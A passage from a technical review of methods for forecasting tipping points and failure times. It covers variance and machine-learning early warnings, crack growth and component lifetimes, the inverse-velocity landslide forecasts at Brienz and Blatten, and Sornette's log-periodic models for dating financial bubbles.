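Maximum-likelihood fitting gives a date even when there is no tipping point, so an obvious improvement is to test whether the data support a tipping point at all. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) introduces TIPMOC, a method that does this using only the variance.

Near a fold, the variance grows as one over the square root of the margin. For several other types of bifurcation, it grows as one over the margin itself. TIPMOC covers both cases with the formula

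V = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

Here u is the slow variable and u_c is its value at the tipping point. The exponent γ should be 0.5 for a fold and 1 for the other types. The constants a and b set the scale of the curve and its starting level.

The analyst measures the variance at successive values of u and, from the eighth value on, fits both this curve and a straight line after each measurement. The analyst compares the fits using the corrected Akaike information criterion, a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. TIPMOC issues a warning when the curve scores at least 10 points better than the line three times in a row, and the fitted u_c is the forecast.

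Masuda tested it on a simulated system with two valleys and a threshold at u = 3.079. The method detected the approaching tipping point in all 100 runs. In one run, the alarm came at u = 2.70 and the method forecast a threshold of 3.19. The table shows results for this and other systems. An estimate counts as close if its error is at most a tenth of the distance from the starting value of u to the true threshold.

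| Simulated system | Detected | True threshold | Mean estimate ± standard deviation | Close estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two valleys | 100% | 3.079 | 3.010 ± 0.299 | 70% |
| Two valleys, u measured at uneven, unknown steps | 93% | 3.079 | 2.942 ± 0.358 | 59% |
| The same, with persistent shocks | 99% | 3.079 | 3.687 ± 3.859 | 32% |
| Overharvested population | 99% | 2.604 | 2.548 ± 0.085 | 91% |
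| Consumer and resource | 100% | 2.600 | 2.379 ± 0.118 | 21% |
| Steadily growing noise, no threshold | 0% | none | none | none |
| Harvested population, no threshold | 0% | none | none | none |

Detecting that a threshold is approaching is clearly more reliable than estimating where it is. The estimates are also worst when the alarm comes early, which is when they would be most useful. In the two-valley runs where the alarm came before u = 2.4, the estimated threshold was well below the true one. A likely reason is that an early alarm requires an early upward bend in the variance. If chance fluctuations produce the bend, the fitted curve rises too soon and the estimate of u_c is too low. Anyone who acts on the earliest warnings will therefore tend to expect the break too soon.

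TIPMOC's lack of false alarms is encouraging, especially because Kendall's τ, the usual measure of a trend, averages 0.87 for the steadily growing noise and only 0.78 for the real approach to a threshold. But that control is rather easy, because its variance rises in a straight line, which is exactly the alternative that TIPMOC compares with its curve. A stable system whose noise grows faster and faster would be a harder control.

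TIPMOC doesn't produce a date by itself either. It estimates a value of the slow variable u, so the forecaster still has to know when u will reach that value. Masuda did not apply it to real data, because there is little experimental evidence so far that the variance near real tipping points follows such a curve.

### Machine-learning predictors

With machine learning, researchers don't have to choose a formula by hand. In 2021 Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated records from many randomly generated models, some approaching one of three types of bifurcation and others not. Given a new record, the network outputs a probability for each type and for no bifurcation. They also tested it on real records, including those of ancient climate shifts. This kind of network helps predict whether a system will tip and what sort of change to expect, but it doesn't give a date.

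Later work extends the approach to rate-induced tipping. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* uses a neural network to find a compact description of the system's behaviour, and takes the error in that description's prediction of the next step as its indicator. For rate-induced tipping, the description also includes the changing conditions. Again, the method warns of tipping but doesn't predict a date. In the simulated examples, autocorrelation and variance rose whether or not the system went on to tip, while the new indicator rose much more in those that did. It also separated the runs of a full climate model that moved to a weak AMOC from those that didn't, but only two of the ten had moved. The real-world tests include an electricity blackout in 1996 and an experiment with cyanobacteria.

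Reservoir computing comes closer to giving a date. A reservoir is a large network with fixed random connections. Only the final layer, which reads the network's activity, is trained, so training is fast. The network learns to predict a system's next state from its present one, and researchers can then study the network in place of the system without writing a model by hand. *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) combines a reservoir with measures of the system's dynamics, fits a curve to the trend in those measures and extends the curve to the tipping point. This still requires extrapolating beyond the data, and in four simulated systems the predictions were accurate only when the lead time was below a certain limit.

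Panahi and colleagues explain why tipping is especially hard to predict in systems resting at a steady state. An oscillating or chaotic system keeps visiting different states, which gives a network many examples of how it behaves, while data from a system at rest contain very little information about the forces around it. Their method uses noise to get that information, because random shocks push the system away from rest and the network can learn from how the system responds.

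More training can't remove the randomness of the event itself. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) simulates 50,000 collapses under the same scenario for fresh water entering the ocean, and their timing varies widely. Runs that collapse are statistically indistinguishable from runs that don't until shortly before the tipping.

Networks can also fail when new data differ from their training data, even in trivial ways, as EWSNet's sensitivity to scaling showed in the lake study. Developers who work on lakes can notice such failures because they have records of lakes that shifted and lakes that did not. Lohmann (2026) points out in *Predicting tipping points* that the modern climate has no previous events on which to check a method. A network meant to date the collapse of the AMOC has to learn from collapses simulated by climate models, and if those models are too stable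 or too unstable, its dates will be too late or too early, respectively.

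## Engineering: measured damage, accelerating movement and time to failure

Engineers who maintain aircraft engines have records of thousands of similar parts, including many that failed, whereas nobody has ever observed the AMOC collapse. They can often measure the damage directly, such as by scanning a part for cracks, and they know from laboratory tests roughly how much damage it can take. This makes it much easier to forecast how long a part will last. Geologists who monitor an unstable mountainside usually have none of these advantages, and their forecasts of when it will give way are much less reliable.

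### Lifetimes of similar parts

The simplest forecast ignores the condition of the individual part and uses only the ages at which others like it failed. The Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull popularised the usual formula in 1951. The share of parts still working at age t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^k)

Here η is the age by which 63 percent have failed, and k determines how the hazard rate changes with age:

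h(t) = (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1)

The hazard falls with age if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. Manufacturing faults tend to cause early failures, which makes the hazard fall with age, while wear and metal fatigue make it rise.

Weibull justified the formula by arguing that a chain breaks when its weakest link does. A chain of n links survives only if every link survives, which has probability S(t)^n. If the links follow the formula, this equals exp(−n(t/η)^k), so the chain follows it too, with the same k and a smaller η. Many parts break at the worst of their small flaws, which may be why the formula fits so many of them.

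The value of k matters a great deal for timing. With η = 10 years:

| k | 5% have failed by | Half have failed by | 95% have failed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 days | 4.8 years | 90 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6.9 years | 30 years |
| 2 | 2.3 years | 8.3 years | 17 years |
| 4 | 4.8 years | 9.1 years | 13 years |
| 10 | 7.4 years | 9.6 years | 11 years |

If k is 10, an airline can replace every part after seven years and avoid nearly all failures. If k is 1, replacing an old part is pointless, because a new one is just as likely to fail next week. In either case, the forecast is the same for all parts of the same age, including one that is already cracked.

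### Crack growth

A crack in a metal part grows slightly each time the load rises and falls. In the early 1960s the American engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues proposed a rule for how fast:

dℓ/dN = C(ΔK)^m, with ΔK = YΔs√(πℓ)

Here ℓ is the crack length, N the number of load cycles, Δs the range of the stress in each cycle and Y a factor for the shape of the part. ΔK measures how strongly the load concentrates at the tip of the crack. C and m come from laboratory tests, and m is between 2 and 4 for many metals. A longer crack concentrates the load more, so it grows faster.

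If m is 4 and Y stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to ℓ², and 1/ℓ falls along a straight line. A crack that grows from 1 to 2 millimetres in 10,000 flights will reach 4 millimetres after another 5,000 and 8 millimetres after another 2,500. The line reaches zero at 20,000 flights, when the crack would be infinitely long. The part breaks before that, when the concentration of stress exceeds the toughness of the metal. If this happens at 20 millimetres, it breaks after 19,000 flights.

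Engineers can use this calculation without knowing when the crack started. Suppose inspectors can reliably find cracks of 2 millimetres or more. The crack takes 9,000 flights to grow from that length to the critical one, so an inspection every 4,500 flights gives them two chances to find it. Engineers do need to know the load, because if the stress is 10 percent higher than expected, that growth takes only about 6,000 flights.

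The inspectors also have to find the crack. In July 1989 a fan disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa, and 112 people died in the crash. The disk had made about 15,500 of its permitted 18,000 flights. Investigators traced the break to a crack that grew from a manufacturing flaw in the titanium. They concluded that inspectors had missed the crack 760 flights before the accident, when it was already about 12 millimetres long.

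Brittle materials may break before a crack is long enough to detect. The critical length is proportional to the square of the toughness, so a material one fifth as tough would break when the crack reached 0.8 millimetres instead of 20. If inspectors can only find cracks of at least 2 millimetres, the part will seem sound until it breaks.

### Remaining useful life

Engineers can track some kinds of damage continuously, such as the wear of a brake pad or the vibration of a bearing. They call the time until the damage reaches its limit the remaining useful life. In a simple model, damage grows by μ units a day on average, with random variation of strength σ, and the part fails when the damage has grown by a further a units. Then

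mean time to the limit = a/μ

variance = aσ²/μ³

The mean is distance divided by speed, or a/μ days. After that time, the random part of the damage has a standard deviation of σ√(a/μ) units. Dividing this by the speed μ converts it into days, and squaring the result gives the variance, aσ²/μ³.

If a = 100, μ = 1 and σ = 2, the forecast is 100 days with a standard deviation of 20. When only 20 units are left, the forecast is 20 days with a standard deviation of 9. The standard deviation is smaller in days, but it has grown from 20 to 45 percent of the forecast time remaining. Of the parts with 20 units left, 5 percent fail within about 9 days and 5 percent last more than 37. A manager who can accept only a 5 percent risk of failure therefore has to replace the part after about 9 days, although such parts last 20 days on average.

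These figures apply when the average speed is known from other parts. If the manager has to estimate it from the first 80 days of this part's own record, the standard deviation rises only from 9 to 10 days. A mistake about the limit causes a larger error. If the part fails at 90 units instead of 100, it has 10 days left when it seems to have 20.

### The failure forecast method

No laboratory test can establish how far a mountainside will move before it falls, and geologists can't see most of the cracks inside it. But they can measure how fast its surface is moving. *When is a rock slope going to fail?*, by the landslide researcher Johannes Leinauer, traces the standard way of turning speed into a date to work by Saito, Fukuzono and Voight between the 1960s and the 1980s. The method assumes that the acceleration grows as the square of the velocity v:

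dv/dt = Av²

where A is a constant. By the chain rule,

d(1/v)/dt = −(1/v²)(dv/dt) = −A

so 1/v falls along a straight line. If it reaches zero at time T, then

1/v = A(T − t)

The forecaster takes T, the time at which the velocity would become infinite, as the date of the failure. In hindsight, this inverse-velocity plot gave nearly the right date for the Brumadinho collapse.

If a slope moves 2 millimetres a day on day 0 and 4 on day 10, the inverse of its velocity, 1/v, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 and at that rate will reach zero on day 20. If the velocity has grown f-fold over D days, D/(f − 1) days are left. The time left also equals the velocity divided by the acceleration, here 4 divided by 0.4, or 10 days. *A reliability evaluation of four landslide failure forecasting methods* (Sharifi, Macciotta and Hendry, 2024) compares this method with three others.

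A real slope never reaches infinite speed, but this hardly affects the forecast date. In the example, the slope moves at 40 millimetres a day on day 19 and reaches 400 millimetres a day only a tenth of a day before the end.

The square in the formula is a more serious problem. *First application of the failure forecast method* (2020) gives the general law as dv/dt = Av^α, where α has to be estimated from the data. The same two readings, 2 millimetres a day on day 0 and 4 on day 10, give very different dates:

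| α | Forecast failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never |
| 1.5 | Day 34 |
| 2 | Day 20 |
| 3 | Day 13 |

When α is 1, the speed grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. A forecaster therefore needs enough measurements to estimate α, and α must not change afterwards.

### Its record on slopes and volcanoes

The method has produced its best results in hindsight. In 1963 a mountainside slid into the reservoir behind the Vajont dam in Italy, sending a wave over the dam and killing about 2,000 people. *Towards Landslide Predictions* fits a related friction model to the recorded movements and gets good predictions up to 20 days ahead. *Spring-block friction model for landslides* (2024) uses part of the Vajont record and predicts a date two to three days too late. Either forecast would have been good enough to save the people in the valley. But the analysts already knew that the slope had fallen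 and that they should fit the model to its last acceleration.

Leinauer thinks no one can forecast a date until a slope begins a sustained acceleration. He monitors the Hochvogel, an Alpine peak with a wide crack through it and up to 600,000 cubic metres of rock on the unstable side. He expects the unstable part to fall within his lifetime but can't yet give a date. For slopes that do accelerate, *An approach for prospective forecasting of rock slope failure time* (Leinauer, Weber and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure meant for use in real time. It detects the start of the acceleration automatically, smooths the data in several ways and gives a range of dates that starts wide and narrows as the failure approaches. The test records came from slopes with a known failure time, so the tests don't give a false-alarm rate.

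*A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning* (Lei and Sornette, 2026) describes two slopes that were monitored in real time. At Preonzo, in Switzerland, the system gave an alarm when the slope's speed crossed a threshold, which doesn't require a forecast of the date, and this led to a timely evacuation before the slope collapsed in 2012. At Veslemannen, in Norway, the slope repeatedly sped up and slowed down, and there were frequent false alarms. The authorities evacuated the houses below it 16 times before most of it fell in 2019.

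Lei and Sornette propose combining three indicators. The first is whether fast movements are becoming more common relative to slow ones. The second is whether any speeds are too extreme to belong with the rest, outliers for which Sornette coined the term "dragon kings". The third is a failure date, estimated by fitting a growth law that Sornette also applies to accelerating prices. The first two determine the warning level, and the date only supports it because the fit is more sensitive to noise and to the choice of procedure. This ranking is sensible, and it is notable because Sornette is a leading advocate of predicting dates. They tested the scheme on Preonzo, Veslemannen and a third slope, all of which failed, so its performance on stable slopes is unknown.

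Volcanologists apply the same mathematics to the rate of small earthquakes or the movement of the ground. *Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes* (2018) notes that they usually do so after the eruption. Rock can break without magma reaching the surface, so even a correct failure date might not be the date of an eruption. *First application of the failure forecast method* uses data from eleven GPS stations at Campi Flegrei, a restless volcanic area near Naples, and calls it "speculative" to interpret the failure time as the start of an eruption.

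### Brienz, 2023

The Swiss village of Brienz stands on a huge, slow landslide. In 2022 geologists identified a faster-moving block of about 2 million cubic metres directly above the village and named it the Insel, or island. *Summary of the 15 June 2023 Brienz/Brinzauls rockslide collapse* (Loew, Huwiler and colleagues, 2023) lists the instruments used to monitor it, including two kinds of radar, 14 permanent satellite positioning stations, cameras and seismometers.

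In September 2022 the experts gave a 60 percent chance that the block would slide faster and shed more rocks, 30 percent that it would turn into a moderately rapid debris slide, and 10 percent that it would come down as a very rapid rock avalanche. By early May 2023 it was moving more than 100 millimetres a day. On 9 May the authorities announced that up to 2 million cubic metres would fall or slide within 7 to 24 days, as Swissinfo reported in *Rockfall danger*. They ordered residents to leave by the evening of 12 May.

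The official window closed on 2 June without a collapse. Swissinfo's *Risk of huge rockslide demolishing Swiss village recedes* reported that on 7 June the head of the early-warning service told villagers a large rockslide had become less likely and that specialists didn't know when or how the rock would come down. The exposed part of the slope was then moving almost a metre a day, about ten times faster than a month before. By the inverse-velocity rule, a tenfold increase in 30 days implies collapse in another 30/9 days, or about three. The block collapsed eight days after the announcement, on 15 June at 11:36 p.m., 13 days after the window closed. About 1.2 million cubic metres came down, and the debris stopped 35 metres from the school.

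The doubts on 7 June were reasonable. The geologist Niels Hovius had explained in an interview with GFZ, the German geoscience research centre, that the movement might die down as the block thinned and friction increased. The experts' forecasts had also been failing for weeks. Loew and colleagues write that they had to revise all predictions continuously because the exponent α kept changing.

Schneider, Loew and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Structural and Dynamic Evolution of Compound Rockslides*. From summer 2022 to early May 2023 the speed grew more or less exponentially, and the method gives no date for exponential growth. Four surges followed, each lasting days to weeks, in which the speed rose sharply and then levelled off. If the speed doubles in three days, the method predicts collapse three days later, but if the speed then stays level, the predicted date moves back. The surges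 became more frequent as the collapse approached, which might have been a better sign than the speed itself. Schneider and colleagues attribute them to new ruptures inside the block and to pieces falling off its front, which changed the balance of forces. Since the problem came from changes in the mountain itself, more precise measurements of its surface would not have solved it.

The evacuation still worked because the authorities did not send people home when the forecast expired. The residents had been out of the village for 34 days when the rock fell.

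### Blatten, 2025

On 19 May 2025, the authorities evacuated about 300 people from Blatten, in another part of the Swiss Alps, because the Kleines Nesthorn, a peak above the village, was breaking up. Petley (2025), writing on 27 May, put the original unstable volume at about 5 million cubic metres. Most of it had by then come down in small falls, which was good for the village, but the debris was landing on the Birch Glacier. The glacier was carrying about 9 million tonnes of debris and moving 10 metres a day. Petley considered it impossible to say with any certainty what would happen next.

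The glacier collapsed at about 3:30 the next afternoon. The avalanche of ice and rock buried 130 houses, according to Geoprevent's *Monitoring Kleines Nesthorn, Lötschental*. Nearly everyone was safe because they had been evacuated nine days earlier for a different event. Christophe Lambiel, a geomorphologist who had followed the crisis, told the European Geosciences Union (EGU) that he first expected the peak to collapse suddenly, and later expected the glacier to fall apart gradually. Other experts seem to have been closer. The news agency AFP reported, in an article carried by TerraDaily, that they knew days ahead that the glacier was likely to fail catastrophically.

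One failure led to another here, and watching only the peak would have been misleading because the peak became less dangerous as it crumbled. Farinotti, Huss and colleagues, in *Fact sheet for the now-collapsed Birchgletscher, Switzerland* (2025), think that the weight of the rock and the friction from faster sliding produced meltwater, which raised the water pressure and reduced the glacier's grip on its bed. Snowmelt and a little rain added more water just before the collapse. According to WSL's *What glacier researchers know about the collapse of the Birch Glacier* (2025), it was still unclear whether outside factors or processes inside the glacier triggered the collapse.

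Earlier cases would not have given a date either. Farinotti and colleagues describe the Sedongpu Glacier in Tibet, which broke away in October 2018, a year after a rock avalanche hit it. Over the last nine months, its speed rose from between 1 and 3 metres a day to 25. Using that final speed as a threshold would have suggested that the Birch Glacier was not yet about to break. The two glaciers differ by a factor of 2.5 in speed and by far more in timing, and there are few others to compare them with. Engineers can test a hundred bearings to find out when they fail, but glaciers loaded with millions of tonnes of rock are rare.

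Signs of trouble at Blatten appeared much earlier. The front of the glacier had advanced about 50 metres since 2019, unlike any other in Switzerland, and ESA's *Satellite radars reveal early signs of slope instability* reports that radar data show instability years before the collapse. These signs justified watching the site, which the authorities did, but not evacuating it in 2019. Useful lead times can be much shorter. Faillettaz, Sornette and Funk (2011), in *Climate warming and stability of cold hanging glaciers*, simulated the 1895 collapse of the Altels glacier, the largest known icefall in the Alps at the time of their study. They concluded that when a glacier of this kind warms at its bed, visible signs appear only a few days before it collapses.

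### Slopes that speed up and then settle

Some slopes accelerate for years without collapsing. La Clapière, in the French Alps, sped up until the late 1980s and then slowed down. *Towards Landslide Predictions* compares it with Vajont and finds that friction at Vajont fell as the slope moved faster, which sped it up further, while friction at La Clapière rose with speed and slowed the slope. The fit for La Clapière uses only the movements up to the peak speed, so in principle it could have shown in advance that the slope would settle. The idea is promising but not yet well tested, because the comparison covers only two slopes and their outcomes were already known.

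The ground under Brienz itself has also slowed down. Kanton Graubünden's *Verpflichtungskredit Projekt Teilumsiedlung Brienz / Brinzauls*, a report by the cantonal government, says that heavy rain from August 2023 raised the water pressure in the slope. The village's speed rose from about 100 centimetres a year to 250 by autumn 2024. An inverse-velocity line through those two speeds would have reached zero around September 2025, but by June 2025 the speed had fallen below 100. The canton attributes most of the slowdown to boreholes that drained the slope, although dry weather probably helped. The method extrapolates from a slope's past movement, so it can't account for future rain or human intervention.

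The authorities evacuated Brienz again in November 2024 because of the debris left on the slope above it. In June 2025 they warned that part of a plateau higher up had accelerated so much that it threatened to collapse, as CP24 reported in *Swiss village evacuated over threat of rockslide* (2025), but it stayed up for another five months. On 24 November a municipal spokesman expected it to fall within "hours to days", possibly with up to 300,000 cubic metres coming down at once, according to Bluewin's *Only hours or days to go until the big rockslide* (2025). The forecast was right about the timing this time, as the plateau reached speeds of up to five metres an hour and broke up within three days. But it crumbled onto the debris below without a major collapse, according to Swissinfo's *Geologists rule out major landslide above Swiss village*.

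| Place and year | What experts expected or feared | Evacuation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brienz, 2023 | On 9 May: a fall within 7 to 24 days | By 12 May | Collapse on 15 June, 13 days after the window closed |
| Blatten, 2025 | Sudden collapse of the peak | 19 May | The peak crumbled, and the glacier collapsed on 28 May |
| Brienz, 2025 | On 24 November: a large fall within hours or days | Since November 2024 | The plateau crumbled by 27 November, with no major collapse |

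The second evacuation of Brienz lasted 62 weeks. In early 2026, experts told residents that they no longer expected long evacuations in the coming years, thanks to the drainage tunnel and the November rockfall (Swissinfo, *Long-term return to landslide-threatened Swiss village deemed possible*). About a third of the population had already signed up to move away for good. The canton's natural hazards commission expects the village to remain in the red danger zone for another ten years or more (Crucitti, 2026, *Brienz GR bleibt noch lange in der roten Gefahrenzone*).

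## Finance: dating bubbles and crises

The growth law that Lei and Sornette fit to moving slopes came out of an older project. Sornette and Johansen (2001) recount in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that in 1991 Sornette was studying how pressure tanks for the Ariane rockets burst, and that he later looked for the same pattern in share prices. Markets are harder to forecast than tanks because no instrument measures the strain in a market, which forecasters have to infer mainly from the price, and because the people who set the price can read the forecast.

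### The log-periodic power law

The theory in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, by Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit, starts from imitation. Each trader tends to copy a few contacts but also has some private opinion. When imitation is weak, buyers and sellers roughly balance. As it strengthens towards a critical level, larger and larger groups come to agree, and a small disturbance can make them all sell at once. The hazard rate of a crash therefore climbs as a critical time t_c approaches:

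h(t) = b(t_c − t)^(−a), with a between 0 and 1

Now suppose a crash would wipe out a fraction κ of the price. Over a short interval dt, investors face an expected loss of κh·dt, and they will hold the asset only if the price rises by enough to make up for it. So as long as no crash happens, d(ln p)/dt = κh(t). Adding this up over time gives

ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m

where m = 1 − a and B = −κb/m. A is the logarithm of the price at t_c. B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1, so the price rises faster and faster. If m is 0.5, its growth rate doubles each time the time remaining falls to a quarter. At t_c the growth rate would be infinite, but the price itself stays finite.

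The full model adds a wave:

ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ)

C sets the height of the wave, ω how quickly it repeats and φ where it starts. Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010), in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets*, attribute the wave to competition between traders who follow the trend and investors who think the price is too high. Because the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, each cycle is shorter than the last by a fixed factor, exp(2π/ω). With a typical ω of 6.36, the factor is 2.7, so if one peak comes 12 months before t_c, the next two come 4.5 and 1.7 months before it.

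The wave matters for dating because a smooth acceleration is hard to pin down in noisy prices, whereas the shortening cycles converge on t_c. Three successive peaks of the wave, at times t₁, t₂ and t₃, are enough to calculate it:

t_c = (t₂² − t₁t₃)/(2t₂ − t₁ − t₃)

Peaks at months 0, 7.5 and 10.3 give a t_c of month 12.0. If the analyst places the third peak half a month too late, t_c moves to month 13.4, so a small error in reading the wave causes a much larger error in the date.

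In this theory, t_c is the end of the bubble and the most probable time for a crash, but the crash may come earlier or not at all. The total hazard up to t_c equals the rise in ln p divided by κ. If the price grows by 50 percent during the bubble and a crash would cut it by 30 percent, the total hazard is 0.405/0.3, or 1.35. The survival formula then gives the chance of reaching t_c without a crash as exp(−1.35), or 26 percent. Yan and colleagues mention a preliminary estimate that about a third of real bubbles end without a crash.

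### A forecast for Shanghai

On 10 July 2009, Bastiaensen, Cauwels and colleagues (2009), including Sornette, announced in *The Chinese Equity Bubble* that China's main share index, the Shanghai Composite, was in a bubble that was about to end. The index had risen 65 percent since the start of the year. They fitted the model to prices up to 9 July ten times, moving the start of the data 15 days later each time, to get ten values of t_c. The 20th to 80th percentile range was 17 to 27 July, and the full range was 10 July to 10 August. They noted that the bubble might end in a crash or a slow decline.

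No crash came within the narrow window. On 29 July the index had its steepest drop since the previous November, at one point losing more than 8 percent, but it recovered and peaked on 4 August. It then fell, ending August down 22 percent, the worst result of 89 indices worldwide. Yan and colleagues, who report these figures, also describe an unpublished update based on data up to 14 July.

| Forecast window | Drop of 29 July | Peak of 4 August |
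|---|---|---|
| 17 to 27 July, the 20% to 80% range | Two days too late | Eight days too late |
| 10 July to 10 August, the range of all ten fits | Inside | Inside |
| 19 July to 3 August, the unpublished update | Inside | One day too late |

People judged the forecast by whichever window they had in mind. On 1 August a reader of the mathematician John Baez's blog wrote that "Sornette was wrong" in the comments to *SSE Composite Index Bubble* (Baez, 2009). By the end of August, Marginal Revolution's *Score One for Econophysics* (2009) treated the forecast as a success and gave only the wider window. A blogger at MIT Technology Review (2009) who had doubted the forecast wrote that he was "forced to eat my words". Baez (2009), in *SSE Composite Index Bubble II*, was less sure what to conclude when an event given a 60 percent chance of happening in late July happens on 4 August instead. He wanted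 a precise statement of what the theory predicts and many more trials, kept secret so that they couldn't affect the market.

The forecasters, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2009), say in *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market* that they successfully predicted the time window. Yan and colleagues agree, but they call the full range of the ten fits a 10 to 90 percent range with an 80 percent probability, which the original forecast did not. They also reproduce a figure that shows the peak inside the window, but some of the fits in that figure use prices up to 31 July, three weeks after the announcement.

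The percentages are doubtful because the spread of ten fits to nearly the same prices shows how much t_c depends on the starting date, not how likely the bubble is to end in a given week. The forecast did identify a market that was about to fall by a fifth, and its timing was off by only about a week, but one case isn't enough to tell how often the method would do as well.

### Dates that move with the data

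The economist James Feigenbaum had raised a more basic problem years earlier in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*. He fitted the model to daily changes in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, before the crash of October 1987. The wave was statistically significant when he used all the data from 1980 on, but not when he left out the last year. Without that year, the best fit put the crash in June 1986, sixteen months too early. The model also fitted the months before a fall of less than 1 percent in 1985.

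Sornette and Johansen replied that the last data before any critical point are the most informative, so discarding them is naive. They would have rejected both of Feigenbaum's awkward fits, because one contained a time constant of 1,285 years and the other an exponent m of 3.53. Their own predictions used data ending at most a few months before t_c. They declined to give the details of their procedure, writing "We are obviously not going to divulge our technique".

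Feigenbaum (2001), in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, replied that this assumes the market was approaching a critical point, which the test was meant to check. He also suspected that they had chosen their rules for rejecting fits to get the results they wanted.

Sornette and Johansen are right that the end of the record should carry the most information if their theory is true. But their reply doesn't help a forecaster much, because if t_c is reliable only in the last few months before a crash, the forecaster needs some other way of knowing that those months have begun. Someone looking at the S&P 500 in the spring of 1986 could not have known that the crash was well over a year away and the fit therefore premature.

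The fitting procedure also favours early dates. Jiang and colleagues point out that the formula can be fitted to any data, so they keep only fits with a negative B, an m between 0 and 1, and a t_c later than the last price. In a later set of forecasts, the group also ignored any t_c more than six months ahead, so the procedure could give only a date within six months or no date at all.

### Back-tests and sealed forecasts

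Sornette and Johansen tested the model beyond hand-picked crashes by fitting it to fifty random 400-week stretches of the Dow Jones index. Six stretches met their criteria for a fit, and all six came before the crashes of 1929, 1962 or 1987. Of 1,000 artificial price series generated by a standard statistical model of market volatility, only two met the criteria. This is decent evidence that the pattern isn't common in ordinary price movements, although, as Feigenbaum argues, ruling out one model of random prices leaves many others.

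They also moved a window of about 18 months through Hong Kong's Hang Seng index from 1980 to 1999, one week at a time. The procedure produced nine alarms. Large falls followed five to seven of them, depending on what counts as large, and the procedure clearly missed one fall. They divided the twenty years into 120 two-month periods, six of which contained crashes, and calculated that nine random guesses would get exactly five right about four times in a million.

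That figure is less impressive than it looks. The criteria came partly from earlier studies of some of the same Hong Kong crashes. Feigenbaum adds that the index fell by 10 percent or more about every two and a half years, so an alarm in any calm period would soon seem correct. Most importantly for timing, an alarm counted as correct even if its t_c was far from the crash.

*Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2013) examined 11 crashes in the same index between 1970 and 2008, with the help of Johansen's program. Only seven had fitted parameters in the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had specified. Some early published fits also contradict the theory, which implies that the fitted price should never fall before the crash because a hazard rate can't be negative. However, the model could have predicted the large fall in the index during the global financial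 crisis.

To avoid the problems of hindsight, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) began a series of sealed forecasts in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*. They wrote each forecast in a document and at first published only its digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the document. They promised to reveal every forecast, right or wrong, and released the documents six months later.

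The first set covered four assets. The group judged that Brazil's main share index and the price of gold had changed course inside their windows. A European corporate bond index had done so just before the forecast came out. Cotton fell 12 percent in 30 days inside its window, but the group's indicators suggested its bubble was still growing. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), a news article on the results, says this could count as "a partial success or a failure".

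The third set of forecasts was much larger. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) gave dated windows for 25 assets in November 2010. They later gave at least 15 of them the top score for timing and at least three the lowest, using scoring they call "somewhat subjective". At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last price used, so the forecasts were closer to one test than to 25 independent ones. London's FTSE 100 got the top score even though its correction came at least two weeks before the index's 20 to 80 percent window opened.

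The experiment was still an advance on most of the field because the forecasters committed to their predictions beforehand and published their failures. It lacked a scoring rule fixed in advance and a comparison with simple guesses. Yan and colleagues report a systematic test with separate training and test periods, but they predict rebounds after a slump, not crashes.

The group has since automated the method. *Real-time prediction and post-mortem analysis of the Shanghai 2015 stock market bubble*, by Sornette, Demos and colleagues, uses a confidence index, the share of fitting windows that yield an acceptable fit. This makes some use of the sensitivity that Feigenbaum complained about, since a pattern that appears in most windows is more credible than one that appears in a few. Other researchers have extended the model. *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic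 Power Law Model* (2025), for example, adds media attention and investor sentiment. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) analyses the 2020 crash in Tehran, but successful fits to past crashes add little to the case that the model can date future ones.

### Credit booms

Economists who study banking crises have had more success with a less ambitious forecast, in which the slow variable is debt. When lending and asset prices rise together, borrowers use their expensive assets to secure more loans, which pushes prices up further. If prices then fall, borrowers have to sell and lenders take losses, which pushes prices down further.

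In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson, Andrei Shleifer and Jakob Sørensen tested how well such booms predict crises, using data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. They counted a boom when credit growth over the previous three years was in the top fifth of the sample and asset price growth was in the top third. They identified business booms from business credit and share prices, and household booms from household credit and house prices. After either kind of boom, the probability of a financial crisis within three years was about 40 percent, compared with about 7 percent when neither credit nor prices were growing unusually fast.

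If the hazard rate were constant over the three years, these figures would correspond to 0.17 and 0.024 per year, a sevenfold difference. An increase that large is a good reason for a regulator to make banks hold more capital, but it is little help in predicting when a crisis will come. At a hazard rate of 0.17, it would take four years for half the countries in a boom to have a crisis, and some would go more than a decade without one.

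The evidence also contains fewer independent cases than the number of countries suggests, because many of the crises happened together in 2007 and 2008. But the result doesn't depend on detecting a faint wave in noisy price data, and it includes the crisis rate in normal times for comparison, which the bubble forecasts mostly lack.

### Do markets slow down before a crash?

Scheffer and colleagues had hoped that critical slowing down would warn of market crashes as well as ecological ones. In 2016 Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues tested this on three American and two European share indices, covering major crashes over the past century. Variance rose before the crashes, but autocorrelation did not.

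That combination suggests stronger shocks rather than slower recovery, and Guttal and colleagues conclude that crashes are probably noise-induced. They propose rising variability as a warning sign but acknowledge that it may give false alarms.

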